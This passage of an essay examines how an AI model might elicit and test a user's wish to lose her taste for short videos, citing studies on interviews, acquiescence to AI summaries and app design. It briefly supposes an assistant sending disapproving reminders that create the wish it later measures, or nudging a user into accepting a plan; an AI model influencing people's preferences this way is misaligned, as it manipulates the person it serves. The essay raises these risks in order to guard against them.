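Much of this procedure depends on conversation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposed that language models should interview people with open-ended questions, because people don't fully understand their own preferences. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues have since trained models to do this better, in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025). They removed answers from a user's profile step by step, then taught the model to ask questions that would recover the missing answers.

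Language models can predict people's opinions quite well from long interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then predicted their answers to a standard social survey. It was right 69.4% of the time when given the interviews, compared with 60.4% when given only facts such as age and gender. The participants gave the same answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time. But giving the model both interviews and surveys did not improve its predictions of what people did in economic games for real money.

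A smaller study also found hard choices difficult to predict. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults, who then answered 25 dilemmas between competing values. A model predicted 40.0% of their answers when given the full interview and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer was right 40.7% of the time.

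Su and colleagues used another model to look for the cause of the errors. In 85% of those it examined, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives, so a more capable model would probably not have helped much. People had described their values and fears in general terms, which seldom showed what they would choose in a particular dilemma. Maya could talk for an hour about the kind of life she admires, and the assistant might still have little idea whether she would swap her videos for films.

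More flexible questions don't seem to solve this. Su and colleagues found that follow-up questions tailored to each person predicted choices no better than fixed ones. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 139 people whose AI interviewer asked follow-up questions with 154 who answered a fixed list. The follow-ups drew out longer and deeper answers, but models built from those answers were no better at predicting reactions to adverts. Adding a person's response to one similar task did improve predictions of their ratings.

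People's actual choices may also convey more about their preferences than a written description. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. An AI given the 13 choices predicted 74% of their later choices, while one given the instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were as useful as the written instructions. The instructions worked better for about a quarter of participants, but people were no better than chance at picking which AI should act for them.

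These results are a good reason to ask Maya about particular evenings instead of her ideals. But all four experiments tested opinions, reactions or choices, not a wish to have different tastes. From a record of Maya's evenings, an assistant would predict more short videos, so if it were judged only by how well it predicts her next evening, it would learn to ignore her wish. The assistant should instead check whether her answers predict choices that depend on the wish, such as whether she goes to the film evenings.

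Even the match between people's stated priorities and their ratings can depend on how researchers measure it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) shows this with people who said which qualities they wanted in an AI's answers and later rated actual answers.

### Does the interviewer change the answers?

Talking to an AI can shift what people say they value, even if the AI gives no advice. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Some participants first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other participants read a fixed AI-written summary.

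People who had talked to a model gave more weight than the readers did to personal goals such as achievement, and less to their ties with others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, and it had almost vanished by the next dilemma. People's ratings of the AI did not predict how much they shifted. If Maya's wish is mainly about spending evenings with her partner, even a neutral conversation could briefly make it look weaker. The assistant should ask her again on another day, before they discuss it.

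Asking Maya to confirm a summary of her views can also mislead the assistant, because people may accept a summary that is wrong. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, ran a survey of 1,800 people in which a chatbot sorted some of their answers into categories and asked whether it had got them right. When people explained their views of the economy, 81% accepted the chatbot's reading, but human coders agreed with it only 72% of the time. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, whereas the coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. If the assistant asks "So you'd like to lose your taste for short videos?", Maya may say yes just to be agreeable. Asking whether she would rather lose the taste or the guilt would make it harder for her to simply agree.

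Clarifying questions can also make people check an assistant's answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant that either asked two questions first or answered at once. Some of the assistant's answers broke a requirement of the task. People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time checking and accepted more of the assistant's answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss faults on topics they had been asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves and respect their reply, but still miss the installation deadline.

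Maya asked only for more sleep, but after several questions about her evenings, she could similarly accept a plan to change her taste. The assistant should state the plan separately, say which of her answers the plan relies on, and let her reject it without giving a reason.

### Objections to testing people's wishes

Poor people can't easily pay to show that a wish is substantive. Suppose that, among people who are short of money, 15% of those with a substantive wish would give up the $5 and 5% of the rest would. If Maya is short of money and refuses, the chance that her wish is substantive falls only from 40% to 37%. With the earlier rates of 70% and 20%, the same refusal would lower it to 20%. An assistant that used one set of rates for everybody would underestimate the chance that a poor person's wish is substantive. It could let Maya give up time instead of money, but someone with two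 jobs may have even less time to spare. If it doesn't know what she can afford, it should give little weight to a refusal.

Other sincere wishes can't be shown through a costly choice. If Maya wished she didn't envy her sister, the assistant would have nothing to lock and nothing to sell her. It should record the costly-choice test as impossible to run rather than failed. Her wish might then stay at 52% after the equal-price test, too low for the assistant to do anything drastic. People with such wishes would get less help than people whose wishes are easy to test, though the assistant could still help in small ways that are easy to undo.

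An assistant can also create the wish that it later measures. If it sends Maya a disapproving reminder every ten minutes, watching becomes unpleasant, and she may sincerely wish that she didn't want to watch. The reminders discourage watching as a fee would, so the assistant should include them in the equal-price test. It should also record her wish before changing anything and ask again after several weeks without reminders. These precautions would separate the assistant's influence from her earlier views, but they can't undo the video app's effect on her tastes before she first stated her wish.

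People can easily give the socially approved answer to a hypothetical question, especially about something as widely criticised as short videos. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) cites research showing that people give such answers more often when they think someone is evaluating them, and less often when questions are neutral, anonymous or about a third person. But an assistant that remembers Maya can't offer anonymity, and a question about other people's evenings may not reveal what she wants for her own.

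Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behaviour instead of ideals. The assistant could ask about last Saturday, when Maya watched for two hours and had no reason to get up on Sunday. She can still give a flattering account of that evening, but the assistant can check it against the phone's records. Asking a language model to imagine Maya's answers would be a poor shortcut, because models also tend to give socially approved answers.

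### What can the assistant do if the wish fails?

Suppose Maya no longer wants to lose her taste for short videos once she imagines sleeping well. The assistant has learned that the videos keep her from sleeping well, so it might suggest watching them after work instead of in bed. If the problem was instead the effort of choosing a film, it could have one ready to play by eight o'clock. Either change would make it easier for her to have the evening she wants without having to like short videos less.

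If the problem is that Maya has trouble stopping, a change to the app may be enough. Lukoff and colleagues built a version of YouTube that let people switch between a page that opened with a search box and one that opened with recommendations. In a three-week trial with 46 people, being able to switch made them feel more in control and more satisfied, and helped them keep to their goals. Maya could start with a search and turn to the recommendations when she wanted them.

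In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that interruptions also helped people stop watching short videos. Their app, tested on 84 people, periodically interrupted the videos with the viewer's live image, a selfie, the viewer's name or a black screen. People were most willing to use the black screen, which the researchers had included only as a comparison. Some preferred their faint reflection in it to a live image of themselves.

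Companies may have some reason to offer such controls. *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage* (Timko and Adena, 2026) reports a field experiment in which design features meant to influence behaviour doubled the time people spent in an app. When the researchers explained the features simply and let people adjust them, people used the app less but were willing to pay more for it. An app funded by advertising would still lose viewing time.

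These measures may also weaken Maya's taste for the videos, and the assistant should tell her so before she agrees. Brookings (2026) reports an estimate that self-control problems account for about a third of social media use, on average. Even if that figure applied to Maya, she would be content with most of her viewing. If she was only repeating what people say about short videos, the assistant can leave her evening viewing as it is.
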